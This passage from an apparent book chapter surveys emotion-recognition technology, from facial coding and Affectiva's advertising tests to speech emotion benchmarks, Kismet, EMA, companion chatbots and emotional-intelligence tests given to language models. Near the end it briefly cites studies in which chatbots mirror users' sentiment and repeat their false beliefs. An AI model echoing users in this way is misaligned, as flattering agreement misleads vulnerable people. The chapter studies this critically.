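A later project, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, shows how labelling is now divided between certified coders and online raters. The researchers trained a network on 467,566 pictures of people copying facial expressions in front of their own webcams. Two certified FACS coders marked the action units in 1,500 of them. The researchers also hired 3,293 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to label a separate set of videos of people's reactions. The raters labelled 324,947 clips, mostly two seconds long, using 42 categories such as awe and "empathic pain".

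Each clip got only two ratings because there were too many clips to collect more. That is reasonable for finding average patterns over thousands of clips, but it gives little information about any single clip, since two raters who disagree leave no majority.

More data solved some of the old problems. Software now processes video as fast as a camera records it, and in 2017 Daniel McDuff and colleagues analysed the facial movements of 750,000 people, which no team of human coders could have done. Other errors persisted. Automatic coders may report different action units when the same face turns to one side, mistake background clutter for faces, or do worse in poor light, with a hand over the mouth, or on the faces of ethnic minorities.

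### Affectiva and the advertisers

El Kaliouby and Picard founded Affectiva in 2009 to sell what they had developed at MIT. Both of its early products, the Q Sensor wristband and the face-reading software, grew out of their research with autistic people. The software's main customers turned out to be advertisers, which fits Nagy's criticism of how developers have used autism.

To test an advertisement, a market research firm recruits viewers who agree to let their webcams film them at home while they watch it. Software scores every frame for smiles, raised brows and other movements, then averages the scores across all viewers to produce a curve that shows, second by second, where people smiled and where they stopped.

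Errors matter less when the software measures an audience's response to an advertisement than when it judges one person. If it mistakes one viewer's yawn for a smile, the error hardly affects an average over hundreds of people. The advertiser also wants to know whether the joke worked overall, so it has no need to know what any particular viewer felt.

The best-known study is *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent* by McDuff, el Kaliouby, Jeffrey Cohn and Picard. They collected more than 12,000 recordings of 1,223 people watching 170 advertisements, a total of 3.7 million frames. Most frames showed no expression that the software could detect, because people watching television at home mostly keep a straight face. The averaged responses still predicted fairly well which advertisements viewers would say they liked. Given one liked and one less liked advertisement, the model would rank them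 correctly about 85% of the time. The figure was 78% for predicting whether an advertisement increased viewers' stated intention to buy the product.

Advertisements were more likely to be effective if the brand appeared just before viewers' positive response peaked, and smiles alone did not lead to sales.

This is better evidence than most of the field had produced, because the viewers were at home, nobody told them what face to make, and the researchers compared the software's output with what viewers said. But the link holds for advertisements, not for individual viewers, and people who say they will buy a chocolate bar may not buy it. Several of the researchers also had a stake in Affectiva. A sceptical client might add that asking viewers whether they liked an advertisement is cheap, and that the researchers used those answers as ground truth. The camera's advantage is timing, because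 few people can say afterwards at which second they lost interest.

By its own count, the company eventually tested more than 100,000 advertisements in over 90 countries, and 28% of the world's 500 largest companies used its software.

Affectiva's main American rival, Emotient, came out of the San Diego laboratory. Marian Bartlett, Javier Movellan and several colleagues founded the company, which also sold face analysis to advertisers and retailers. Apple bought Emotient in January 2016 and, as usual with its small acquisitions, declined to say how it planned to use the technology.

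### Emotion scores for any developer

Affectiva and Emotient sold mostly to businesses with a particular use in mind, but in November 2015 Microsoft released a test version of an online service that any programmer could use. The programmer's software sent a picture to Microsoft's computers, which found each face and returned eight numbers, one each for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and a neutral expression. Amazon followed a year later with Rekognition, which cost about a tenth of a cent per picture and estimated emotions, age, gender and whether the person was wearing glasses.

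Developers no longer needed a dataset, a trained network or any knowledge of psychology. This was convenient for sorting holiday photographs, but it also meant that someone building a recruitment tool could add emotion scores in an afternoon without learning how the labels were produced.

If the service returns 0.92 for happiness and 0.07 for neutral, the 0.92 is the network's confidence that the picture belongs with those that annotators called happy. It is easy to misread this as meaning that the person is 92% happy, or that there is a 92% chance that the person is happy. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its emotion scores.

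### Into the car

In March 2018 Affectiva launched a product for cars that used cameras to monitor the driver and passengers. In May 2021 Smart Eye, a Swedish company that makes eye-tracking systems for carmakers, agreed to buy Affectiva, a competitor, for 73.5 million dollars, mostly in shares. Smart Eye already had contracts to put cameras in front of drivers, and Affectiva had software for interpreting the rest of the face and millions of recordings to train it on.

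A driver-monitoring system usually has a small camera behind the steering wheel or near the mirror, with an infrared light so that it works at night. The software tracks the driver's eyelids, gaze direction and head angle. Many systems can also detect a phone in the driver's hand, a cigarette or an unfastened seat belt. Affectiva's version could also track facial expressions, count passengers and identify objects left on the seats.

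European law has made part of this compulsory. Every new car in the European Union has had to have a system that warns drowsy drivers since July 2024, and one that warns distracted drivers since July 2026. At 50 kilometres an hour or more, the distraction system must warn a driver who looks away from the road, for example at a phone in their lap, for about three and a half seconds. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 100 metres in that time.

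Neither rule requires a car to estimate anyone's emotions. The drowsiness rule does not require a camera, and some manufacturers instead rely on changes in how the driver steers.

Drowsiness is much easier for a camera to detect than anger. A common measure is the share of time during which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. If a driver's eyes are that far closed for nine seconds in a minute, the share is 15%, and the car should probably sound an alarm. People close their eyes as they fall asleep, and a driver whose eyes are shut cannot see the road, whatever the cause. An angry driver might scowl, stare blankly ahead or laugh, and a driver who scowls might have the sun in their eyes.

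It is also easier to check whether the system was right. Researchers can keep volunteers awake all night, put them in a simulator, and record their brain activity and how often they drift out of their lane. The European rules refer to a scale on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9, so self-report is used here too. But several independent measures can confirm those ratings, as with the epilepsy watch.

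Drowsiness detection can also fail. Sunglasses can hide the eyes, a badly trained system can mistake naturally narrow eyes for half-closed ones, and some people become dangerously tired with their eyes open. But an unnecessary warning only briefly annoys the driver, and the obvious response to a correct one is to stop and rest, whereas carmakers have not found an equally obvious response to a driver who seems sad.

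## Hearing emotion in speech

A company that wants to know whether a telephone caller is angry has only the caller's voice and words to go on. The viewers in Affectiva's tests showed no expression most of the time, but a caller has to speak, so there is always something to analyze. However, a voice changes for many reasons besides emotion, such as asking a question, talking over traffic or having a cold.

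### What changes in a voice

The vocal folds, two flaps of tissue in the throat, open and close more than a hundred times a second when most adults speak. The faster they open and close, the higher the pitch. Loudness depends mainly on how hard the lungs push air past them. Timing includes the speed of talking, the length of the pauses and the syllables the speaker stretches.

Voice quality distinguishes a breathy voice from a harsh one at the same pitch and loudness. Engineers measure it partly through jitter, the small variation in length from one cycle of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer, the corresponding variation in strength. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular vibration with the hiss around it, so a breathy voice has a low ratio.

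*The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and Batliner, 2009) gave researchers a standard way to turn a recording into numbers. Software cuts the sound into very short slices and takes 16 measurements of each, including pitch, energy, the harmonics-to-noise ratio and twelve numbers that describe the balance of low and high frequencies. It also calculates how fast each measurement is changing, which makes 32. It then summarises each of the 32 over the whole phrase with twelve statistics, such as the average, the range and the slope, which gives 384 numbers however long the phrase is.

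Suppose the pitch at four evenly spaced moments in a phrase is 200, 210, 230 and 260 cycles per second. The average is 225, the range is 60, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 20 per step. If the pitch fell through the same values instead, the average and range would be the same but the slope would be −20. A classifier that received only the average could not distinguish the two phrases.

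In *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022), Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested pretrained networks that take in the raw sound wave and produce a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds. The networks had learned by predicting hidden stretches of recordings, in some cases using 60,000 hours of audiobooks. The researchers then adjusted them using 62 hours of podcast speech that listeners had rated for arousal, valence and dominance.

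### Arousal from the sound, valence from the words

An angry person tends to tense up and push out more air, which makes the voice louder and higher. An overjoyed person does much the same. Pitch and loudness are therefore fairly good signs of arousal but, like skin conductance, poor signs of whether someone is angry or overjoyed.

Wagner and colleagues' results show the gap and how newer networks narrowed it. The scores below are concordance correlations with the listeners' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

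| Network | Arousal | Valence | Valence when a synthetic voice reads the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, no pre-training | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| wav2vec 2.0, "robust" version | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| HuBERT, large version | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Arousal scores improved only modestly, while valence scores went from poor to nearly as good as those for arousal. The last column suggests that the newer networks improved on valence by using the words spoken rather than the tone of voice. The researchers had a speech synthesiser read transcripts of some of the clips aloud, which removed the original speaker's delivery. The older network's valence score fell to zero, but the two newer ones kept most of theirs. They had evidently learned to pick up the meaning of words directly from the sound, without a transcript.

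Tone and the networks' unfamiliarity with synthetic voices may each still account for some of the difference between the original and synthetic scores. But when the researchers gave the two best networks an analysis of the transcript as well, the networks' valence scores did not improve, presumably because they already had most of that information.

A network that relies on words to judge valence, or how positive or negative an emotion is, may not suit buyers who want to detect what words leave out. If a caller says "Well, that's just great" after a third transfer, the network may well classify the remark as positive. Its ability also may not carry over to another language. Scripted recordings cause a further problem for researchers, because if the actors always read the same sad lines sadly, a network can score well by learning the lines.

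### Children and a robot dog

In the early 2000s, most collections of emotional speech were small and acted, and laboratories divided them into training and test sets in different ways, so their scores were hard to compare. Schuller and colleagues organised the 2009 challenge to give everybody the same natural recordings and the same test.

The recordings came from 51 German-speaking children aged 10 to 13 at two schools, who talked to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The children believed Aibo was responding to their commands, but a hidden operator was making it perform a fixed sequence of actions, some of them disobedient, to provoke a reaction. Five advanced linguistics students listened to the nine hours of speech and labelled every word.

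Most of the children's speech was not very emotional. At least three of the five students labelled 39,169 of the 48,401 words "neutral". A majority chose "joyful" for 101 words, "angry" for 84 and "surprised" for none, while 4,707 words had no majority label. The most common label after neutral was "emphatic", followed by "motherese", the warm tone that adults use with babies and these children used with a robot. Cowie and Schröder had argued that everyday speech would be like this, with few outbursts and a lot of mild emotion.

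The organisers joined the words into 18,216 short phrases and set two tasks. The first was to separate negative phrases from all others. The second was to label each phrase as anger, emphatic, neutral, positive or none of these. Entrants trained their systems on speech from one school and tested them on speech from the other, so no child appeared in both sets.

The first task tested for negative emotion less than its name suggests, because the organisers counted emphatic speech as negative. Emphatic words made up about four fifths of the words with a negative majority label, so a system could do quite well by detecting when a child was speaking firmly to a dog.

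Because so many phrases were neutral, the organisers ranked entries by average recall rather than by the share of correct answers. Recall is the share of a class that the system labels correctly, and average recall gives every class the same weight, however rare it is. In a test with 90 neutral clips and 10 angry ones, a program that always answers "neutral" is right 90% of the time, but its average recall is only 50%, the mean of 100% for neutral and 0% for anger. A second program that correctly labels 7 of the 10 angry clips and 63 of the 90 neutral ones has a lower accuracy, 70%, but a higher average recall, also 70%.

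Which version of the organisers' own classifier did better on the five-class task depended on the measure. When they trained it on the original data, it was 65.6% accurate, barely better than always answering "neutral", and its average recall was 28.9%. When they balanced the training data so that rare classes counted for more, accuracy fell to 39.2% but average recall rose to 38.2%. They used the second version as the baseline for the contest.

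Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, tested 43 later neural networks on the same recordings and tuned the five most promising for each task.

| Average recall | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 20% |
| Organisers' baseline, 2009 | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| Winning entries, 2009 | 70.3% | 41.7% |
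| Best 2009 entries combined | 71.2% | 44.0% |
| Best retested network, 2025 | 71.7% | 45.4% |

Fifteen years of work raised the winning scores by between one and four percentage points. Even this gain is overstated, because the researchers chose the settings that did best on the test set to see how high a score they could reach. They found almost no relationship between a network's score and its year of publication or its size. This finding is less certain because all 43 networks had the same training settings at first, and several learned nothing with them, including well-known recent ones.

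Disagreement among the listeners may also lower the scores, as it did with the face pictures from the web. But the networks were only slightly more likely to disagree on phrases that divided the listeners, so a network can misjudge a phrase that any person would get right.

### Why acted speech gave better scores

Schuller and colleagues admitted that researchers, themselves included, had usually tested their systems on selected, clear examples. On the robot-dog recordings, an earlier four-class test gave an average recall of a little over 65% on phrases with a majority label. When the researchers kept only the most typical examples of each class, recall rose to nearly 80%. With two classes, it could exceed 90%. The children and microphones were the same, so leaving out the unclear phrases was enough to make the technology look much better.

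For EmoDB, a widely used Berlin collection of emotional speech, ten professional actors recorded ten emotionally neutral German sentences in a studio, speaking them in each of several emotions. Researchers commonly use only the recordings in which most listeners recognised the intended emotion.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained networks on natural podcast speech to recognise anger, happiness, sadness and a neutral state. The best network reached an average recall of 61% on new podcast clips before tuning and 65% after it. On EmoDB, a collection of acted speech, the untuned network scored 81% without any training on those actors. Systems usually do worse on unfamiliar material than on the kind they learned from, and the researchers attributed the higher score to the acted speech being much easier. But on another acted collection, with longer scripted and improvised dialogues, the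 network scored 62%, about the same as on podcasts.

The podcast scores probably also overstate how well a product would perform. The test left out clips marked as ones on which listeners could not agree, but a product would have to give some answer for them. It would also have to cope with noise. When the researchers mixed in city sounds as loud as the speech, the network's score dropped from 61% to 55%.

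### Prompts for the agent

Call-centre software can monitor both sides of a conversation and put advice on the agent's screen. Cogito, a Boston company with roots in MIT research, sold a well-known version that displayed a coffee cup if the agent sounded tired and a heart if the moment seemed to call for empathy. These prompts rely largely on things that software measures well, such as talking speed, long silences and how often the speakers interrupt each other. Agents can ignore unhelpful prompts.

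Alarms about angry callers are harder to get right because most callers are not angry. Suppose a program recognises 70% of angry callers and 70% of calm ones, roughly the level of the best two-class results above. If 100 out of 1,000 callers are angry, the program will flag 70 of them, along with 270 of the 900 calm callers, so about four out of five alarms will be false. That may be tolerable if an alarm only reminds the agent to slow down, but much less so if a manager uses the flags to monitor employees.

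Accuracy also varies by speaker. Among the 19 podcast speakers with enough clips for a separate score, Wagner and colleagues found that the networks did well on most but badly on one or two. A caller whose voice caused similar errors would get poor results on every call, and neither the caller nor the company would know why.

Many companies analyse only a transcript of each call, which lets a supervisor see what the score was based on but leaves out shouts and long pauses. In September 2026 the Boston company Modulate raised 25 million dollars for Velma, a system that analyses the voice signal directly (Dina, 2026, *Modulate raises $25M to sell AI that listens to voice calls*). The research supports this approach for detecting arousal, but gives less reason to expect that sound alone will show whether an excited caller is pleased.

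### Amazon's Halo band

In 2020 Amazon introduced the Halo band, a fitness tracker with microphones and an optional voice analysis feature called Tone. Users first read a few quotations aloud so that Tone would recognise their voice and ignore other people's. It then took short samples of their speech through the day, or sampled it continuously for up to 30 minutes if they pressed a button before an important conversation.

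Amazon's Tone scored positivity (how happy or sad the user sounded) and energy (how excited or tired), which are close to valence and arousal. Amazon wrote that the software used qualities such as pitch, intensity, tempo and rhythm to predict how other people would describe the user's tone. This claim was more careful than most in the industry because it was about how users sounded, not what they felt. But in its description, Amazon mentions only the sound of the voice, which indicates energy well but positivity much less reliably, and gives no accuracy figures for either.

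In the announcement, an Amazon employee working at home with three children under four describes checking Tone for signs that he was taking stress out on his family. He thought this took a burden off his wife, who no longer had to point it out. But Tone was meant to predict the impressions of listeners, including his wife, so if the band's reading had differed from hers, hers would have been right by definition.

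Amazon processed the speech samples on the phone and then deleted them, but people still disliked the idea. In December 2020, Senator Amy Klobuchar pressed federal health regulators about Halo's collection of voice and body-scan data, according to The Hacker News (2026). Amazon left the microphones out of the next model in 2021 and ended support for the Halo line on 31 July 2023, when the devices stopped working and recent buyers got refunds.

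There is little evidence that Amazon closed Halo because of its tone-of-voice feature. Fortune (2023) described the closure as part of wider cost-cutting, and Trusted Reviews' *Amazon’s Halo has slipped as fitness tracker division shut down* reported that an internal email cited a crowded market. Amazon also gave up Halo's bedside sleep tracker, which had nothing to do with tone of voice. The removal of the microphones two years earlier is better evidence that customers objected to the feature.

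### Models that take in the sound itself

A voice assistant can handle a remark like "Well, that's just great" in three ways. The oldest is to turn the speech into text, give the text to a language model, and have a synthetic voice read out the reply. The text leaves out the speaker's tone, so the model has to infer the emotion from the words and the earlier conversation.

The second way is to add a separate emotion classifier. It might return 0.6 for anger and 0.3 for neutral, and the assistant's software can pass those numbers to the language model along with the text. This is easy to test, and a developer can switch it off. But the language model receives only what the classifier's labels can express, so it gets no sign that the caller laughed halfway through or sounded close to tears if there is no label for that.

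In the third design, an audio network turns the sound into lists of numbers that go straight into the language model, which processes them as it does words. A developer can ask the model to describe the voice in a sentence, without a fixed list of emotions to choose from, but the tone can also influence its reply when nobody has asked about emotion. This makes the design more flexible but harder to check, because there may be no label to compare with a person's judgement.

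Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' 2025 benchmark covers sound-based classifiers and, separately, language models that received only transcripts. Speech models of the third kind belong to neither group, so the 65% on podcasts is not an estimate of their performance. Wagner and colleagues' experiment suggests that a good test would have actors speak the same bland sentence in several tones, so that a model cannot rely on the words. The actors would also speak cheerful words miserably, to show whether the model follows the words or the tone.

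Large companies expect this design to matter. Hume AI, a New York company led by the psychologist Alan Cowen and built on his research, sold developers tools for measuring vocal and facial expression and for building voice assistants that respond to it. In January 2026 Google DeepMind hired Cowen and about seven of Hume's engineers to improve the voice features of its Gemini models. It also licensed some of Hume's technology, according to TechCrunch's *Google snags team behind AI voice startup Hume AI* (2026), which cites *Wired*. Google did not buy Hume, which continues to supply other AI firms. Hume's new chief executive, Andrew Ettinger, said Google's rights were "non-exclusive".

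Newer companies are trying to remove the turn-taking as well. Nuance Labs, a Seattle company founded by former Apple researchers in 2025, is developing a single model that takes in and produces conversational cues at the same time, according to *Seattle’s Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression* (Schlosser, 2026). Such a model could change its expression while the user is still talking, as a human listener does.

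Chinese companies showed similar products at an artificial intelligence conference in July 2026. One visitor attraction analysed a few spoken sentences and issued a "voice personality card", and a teaching program adjusted its wording and pace to the pupil's state. The business news outlet Yicai found in *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026) that noise in the hall made the results less reliable. It also pointed out that good emotion labels are hard to collect in large numbers, which was also the complaint in 2009.

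### Meta's patent application

Meta filed a patent application on 16 December 2025 for a system that would follow a person's mood all day. The US patent office published the application on 2 July 2026. According to The Hacker News, smart glasses, a phone, a watch or a home speaker would record the user's speech and transcribe it. A model would then analyse the words along with the tone, the pace, and any sighs or laughter. It would label each stretch of sound with an emotion, note the time, the place and what the user was doing, and produce a summary after a day or a month.

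Part of the application describes a fitness coach that eases off when the user sounds discouraged and may "admonish" a user who seems to be slacking. But the three independent claims cover only the emotional analysis. Some versions would also use pupil size, blinking and the way the user handles their phone.

One sample summary in the filing begins, "You sigh most frequently before bed, and you're happiest when with friends." The claim about sighing is a count, which could be correct if the system can distinguish sighs from yawns, though a sigh before bed might express sadness or relief. The claim about happiness is an inference, and it could be wrong because people laugh more in company, partly out of politeness, and someone who is content reading alone makes no sound to record.

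One sensible safeguard in the design is that each reading would come with a "citation", such as the harsh words that led the system to report anger, so a user could look at the evidence and disagree. A Garmin stress score comes with no such evidence. A citation would be less helpful for a sigh, because a recording of the sigh would not be enough to establish what it meant.

Meta has applied for a patent on an AI system that listens to a person's voice all day, but has not been granted one, although The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) reported that it had. A patent would only give Meta the right to stop others from using the invention, and the patent office does not require applicants to show that a mood detector's results match how people feel. Meta told reporters that its patents often cover ideas that "may or may not be implemented", and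 it has not announced a device that uses the system.

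## Machines that respond to emotion

Once a machine has estimated how a person feels, it has to use that estimate, even if only to change the wording of a message. A very simple machine can still get a social reaction. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) described experiments at Stanford University in which experienced computer users still applied social rules to machines. For instance, they found praise of a computer more believable coming from somebody else than from the computer itself.

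In the best-known of these experiments, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it higher when that same computer asked for the rating than when a second computer across the room asked or when they filled in a paper form. They were polite to it even when it displayed only text. In another experiment, with 48 people, Nass's group gave computers a dominant or submissive manner, and people preferred the computer whose manner was like their own. Nass (1996) predicted that people would also treat a computer as a teammate if they shared an identity with it and depended on it.

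The effect may depend on the machine being new. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and found that people were no longer polite to a desktop computer. However, desktop computers don't usually ask users how they feel, so the finding may not apply to machines that do.

### A computer that apologises

In the late 1990s Picard's student Jonathan Klein built a program that asked users how they felt. In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, Klein, Moon and Picard (1999) tested whether the program could calm people they had just frustrated on purpose.

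Researchers recruited 70 people, mostly MIT students, to test what they described as a new web-based game. Each player steered a character through a maze for five minutes, collecting treasure for a chance to win $100. For half the players, the character kept freezing while the clock ran. The researchers blamed the internet, but the game ran on the computer in the room and the delays were programmed.

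The computer then asked the players about the game in one of three ways. The first version ignored their feelings and gave them no chance to mention the delays. The second let them vent by describing the problem and their emotions. The third asked mostly the same questions but also replied to the answers. If a player rated their frustration at 8 out of 10, the program wrote that they seemed to have felt terribly frustrated and asked if that was right. If they agreed, it said "That must feel lousy" and apologised for its part in the experience. If they disagreed, it apologised for the mistake and let them correct it.

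This program had no sensor and no classifier. The player supplied a number, and the number selected a sentence that Klein had written beforehand.

Finally, everyone played the game again, this time without delays or a prize. The researchers had made the game dull on purpose, and players could stop after three minutes or continue for up to twenty. Klein's master's thesis, *Computer Response to User Frustration* (1998), gives the average playing times.

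| How the computer treated the player's feelings | No delays in first game | Delays in first game |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 8 min 4 s | 11 min 38 s |
| Let the player vent | 7 min 34 s | 9 min 0 s |
| Replied with sympathy | 11 min 43 s | 16 min 8 s |

After the delays, players who got sympathy kept playing about four and a half minutes longer than those the computer ignored, and seven minutes longer than those who vented. That is a large difference for a few lines of canned text, although each group had only 11 or 12 people.

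It is less clear that the program relieved frustration. Klein had expected frustrated people to give up sooner, but in all three groups, players who had experienced delays played longer than those who had not. The researchers explained this as a rebound, since a game that starts running smoothly is a pleasant surprise. That is plausible, but it makes playing time a doubtful measure of frustration. Players who had experienced no delays, and so had less to recover from, also played more than three and a half minutes longer when they got sympathy. Players who got sympathy did not report being more satisfied after the second game. Nass's work suggests that they may instead have kept playing out of politeness to a computer that had offered them sympathy.

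In Klein, Moon and Picard's experiment, an apology kept people using the system that had annoyed them. This result would interest a company with a frustrating product, because an apology costs less than a repair. In the summary of a longer version of the paper, the researchers acknowledged that others could misuse the method.

### Kismet's drives and faces

Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT, kept responding for as long as somebody stood in front of it, whereas Klein's program stopped after one or two replies. Kismet was about one and a half times the size of an adult's head and had movable eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. It had four cameras, and the visitor wore a small microphone.

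*Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) explains how the robot turned what it perceived into facial expressions. Its software classified the visitor's tone of voice as praise, scolding, a bid for attention, soothing or neutral speech, without using the meaning of the words. Its cameras supplied the position, size and speed of faces and toys.

Kismet's response to these perceptions depended on three drives: to be with people, to play with toys and to rest. Like hunger, each drive grew stronger over time unless something satisfied it. Each also had a comfortable middle range. The social drive drifted towards "lonely" when nobody was around and towards "overwhelmed" when a visitor came too close or moved too much. The drives changed the meaning of what Kismet perceived, so a colourful toy was welcome if the robot was due some play but unwelcome if it was seeking a face.

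The software then scored each relevant perception from −1250 to 1250 on arousal, valence and stance. Stance ran from withdrawing to approaching. Breazeal added it because anger and fear are both unpleasant, high-arousal states, but an angry creature advances and a frightened one retreats.

Suppose a visitor shakes a toy right in front of Kismet's eyes. The software scores this threat at 1200 for arousal, −1000 for valence and −1000 for stance. Each emotion has its own region on the three scales, and this combination falls within the region for fear. The emotions then compete, and the one with the highest activation wins. Activation is a sum of four terms:

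activation = fit with the current scores + a fixed bias + persistence − decay

The bias makes some emotions easier to trigger than others. Persistence stops the robot from switching rapidly between emotions, and decay returns it to normal within seconds.

An earlier version averaged all the scores. If Kismet was tired, its low arousal cancelled out the high arousal from the threatening toy, and the robot showed no fear when it should have protected itself. In the later version, each emotion ignored the scores that did not fit it, so tiredness no longer reduced fear.

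The software made each face by blending nine stored expressions according to the three scores. High arousal made the face look more surprised, for example, and negative valence made it look unhappier. Three of the nine expressions were for intense anger, fear and disgust, and the software used them only when the scores were close to those emotions.

Fear had two thresholds. Kismet first looked frightened, and it shut its eyes and turned its head away only if the threat continued. The delay gave the visitor a chance to notice the expression and lower the toy, which would bring the scores back to normal. So the visitor's reaction was part of how the system worked. Visitors in Breazeal's tests did use the robot's face to check whether their praise or scolding had got through.

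Breazeal put words such as "emotion" and "lonely" in quotation marks when she applied them to Kismet. She was also open about the purpose of expressions such as the robot's sad face, which was meant to draw sympathy and attention from whoever was looking after it.

### EMA and the pigeon

Kismet's designer decided in advance how unpleasant a looming toy was. In EMA, the appraisal program that Gratch and Marsella built, how bad an event is depends on its effect on the agent's goals, so the same event can produce different emotions as the situation changes.

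Marsella and Gratch (2009) illustrate this in *EMA* with an accident in their laboratory. They were filming two actors when a pigeon flew through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, one actor seemed to go from surprise through fear and aggression to concern for the bird. The researchers gave the EMA program a description of the scene, including the actor's umbrella, the actions available to the actor and the bird, and how much the actor wanted to avoid injury. The program then produced the following sequence.

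| What changes | How EMA appraises it | Emotion | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound at the window | Unexpected | Surprise | Look towards it |
| The bird approaches and may attack | Injury is undesirable, possible and hard to prevent | Fear | Run away |
| The bird is now far enough away to hit | Injury is still undesirable, but easier to prevent | Anger | Plan to strike it |
| The umbrella can be raised | This would help, and it is feasible | Hope | Raise the umbrella |
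| The bird gets caught in the other actor's hair | The bird is hurt, but the actor can do something about it | Anger | Help the bird |

In the second row, the bird's attack threatens the actor's goal of staying unhurt. EMA searches for an action that would stop the attack and finds hitting the bird with the umbrella, but the bird is too close for a good swing. Control is therefore low, and the program labels the state as fear, which a virtual human can display on its face. Low control also favours avoidance, so the agent backs off. After about 300 milliseconds it has room to swing. The threat remains, but the agent can now hit the bird, so the program changes the label from fear to anger.

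The strength of the emotion depends on how likely the bad outcome is and how much it matters. If an injury counts as −100 and has a 50% chance, the threat has a strength of 50. When the bird gets tangled in the other actor's hair, the chance of an attack falls to zero, so the threat disappears. EMA also maintains a mood that changes more slowly and can determine which of two equally strong emotions prevails.

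The last row shows a mistake by EMA. People who see an injured bird usually feel sorry for it, but EMA had no rule for sympathy, and its nearest match was anger. Marsella and Gratch point this out and suggest adding rules for emotions felt on behalf of others. They also say that their description of the scene was a best guess at what was in the actor's mind, and that they could adjust the timings to fit the video. The pigeon example therefore shows how the program works but does not test whether people work the same way. In earlier studies, they had compared EMA with people's responses to imagined situations and found good agreement.

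EMA's advantage is that a programmer can find the reason for every emotion. If the agent was afraid, for example, the reason might be that it expected an injury it could not prevent. The disadvantage is that somebody has to write down the goals, actions and probabilities for each new scene. That is practical for a training exercise with a fixed setting, but unworkable for a companion whose owner might want to talk about a divorce one day and a football match the next.

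### From robot pets to Replika

The first companion machines avoided this problem by not holding conversations. Sony's robot dog Aibo went on sale in 1999, and many care homes have since used Paro, a Japanese robot seal that moves and makes noises when people stroke it or talk to it. Because Paro resembles an animal, few people expect it to give advice. Breazeal later founded a company to sell Jibo, a talking robot for the home, which reached customers in 2017. The company soon failed, and in 2019 the robot told its remaining owners that its servers would shut down.

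A companion app is much cheaper than a robot. Replika, which the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda launched in 2017, gives each user a chatbot that remembers personal details and can act as a friend or a romantic partner. Kuyda had earlier made a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. In February 2023 her company removed the app's erotic role-play, and many users said their companion's personality had changed overnight and that they were grieving for it.

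*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people who become emotionally dependent on Replika often see it as having needs and feelings that they must look after. Kismet's sad face relied on the same impulse and helped visitors keep the robot's drives in balance. Those visitors interacted with Kismet only in the laboratory, whereas Replika users have the app with them all day.

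Fang and colleagues also note that Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, was handling 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google's search volume. People spent roughly four times as long with companion chatbots as with general ones such as ChatGPT. But general chatbots have far more users, so even if only a small share of them relied on a chatbot for emotional support, that would be a great many people.

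### Responding to words alone

Programs gave sympathetic-sounding replies long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, which looked for keywords and turned the user's statements into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask, "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy?" Some people confided in it, although it kept hardly any record of what they said.

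A large language model also works from text, but very differently. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, including novels, letters, advice columns and forum arguments, in which people describe what happened to them and how they felt. To predict this text well, the model has to learn which feelings tend to go with which situations and how people tend to reply. Developers then train it to give answers that human raters prefer, which are usually kind and helpful ones.

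Suppose a user types, "I got the job. Dad would have loved this." A program searching for emotion words would find "loved" and might report happiness. A language model's training data includes many sentences in which "would have" refers to somebody who has died, so its reply will probably congratulate the user and also mention the father. It can do this without a camera, a microphone, or the list of the user's goals that EMA would need. The model may well have formed something like a "grief" variable internally, though nobody programmed one in, and Tak and Gratch set out to investigate this possibility.

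*The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* describes two routes to emotional competence. Engineers can build a system for one emotional task and test it on that task, or the ability can emerge in a system they trained for something more general.

The two routes can also be combined. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on naming the emotion that a described situation would produce. One version of the instructions told the model to appraise the situation before answering, much as EMA does, but in ordinary sentences. The model did far better than chance overall, and its score varied with the wording of the instructions.

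A model that works from text also depends on what the user chooses to write. It cannot check whether someone who types "I'm fine" is crying, though models that take in sound have more evidence. It may also agree with the user too readily. Fang and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots mirrored the sentiment of a user's messages and tended to repeat the user's beliefs even when these were false. Someone who writes that all their friends hate them may want sympathy, but would be worse off if the chatbot agreed.

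### Emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists have tests for how well people understand emotions, and a language model can take the written ones. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five written tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. In one question, the test-taker has to choose what Alfonso most likely feels when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace, and the correct answer is relief.

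| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Best way to handle a negative situation (STEM) | 78% | 52% |
| Which emotion a situation produces (STEU) | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a longer story describes (GEMOK-Blends) | 85% | 67% |
| How to manage one's own emotions at work (GECo Regulation) | 86% | 56% |
| How to deal with a colleague's emotions (GECo Management) | 75% | 45% |

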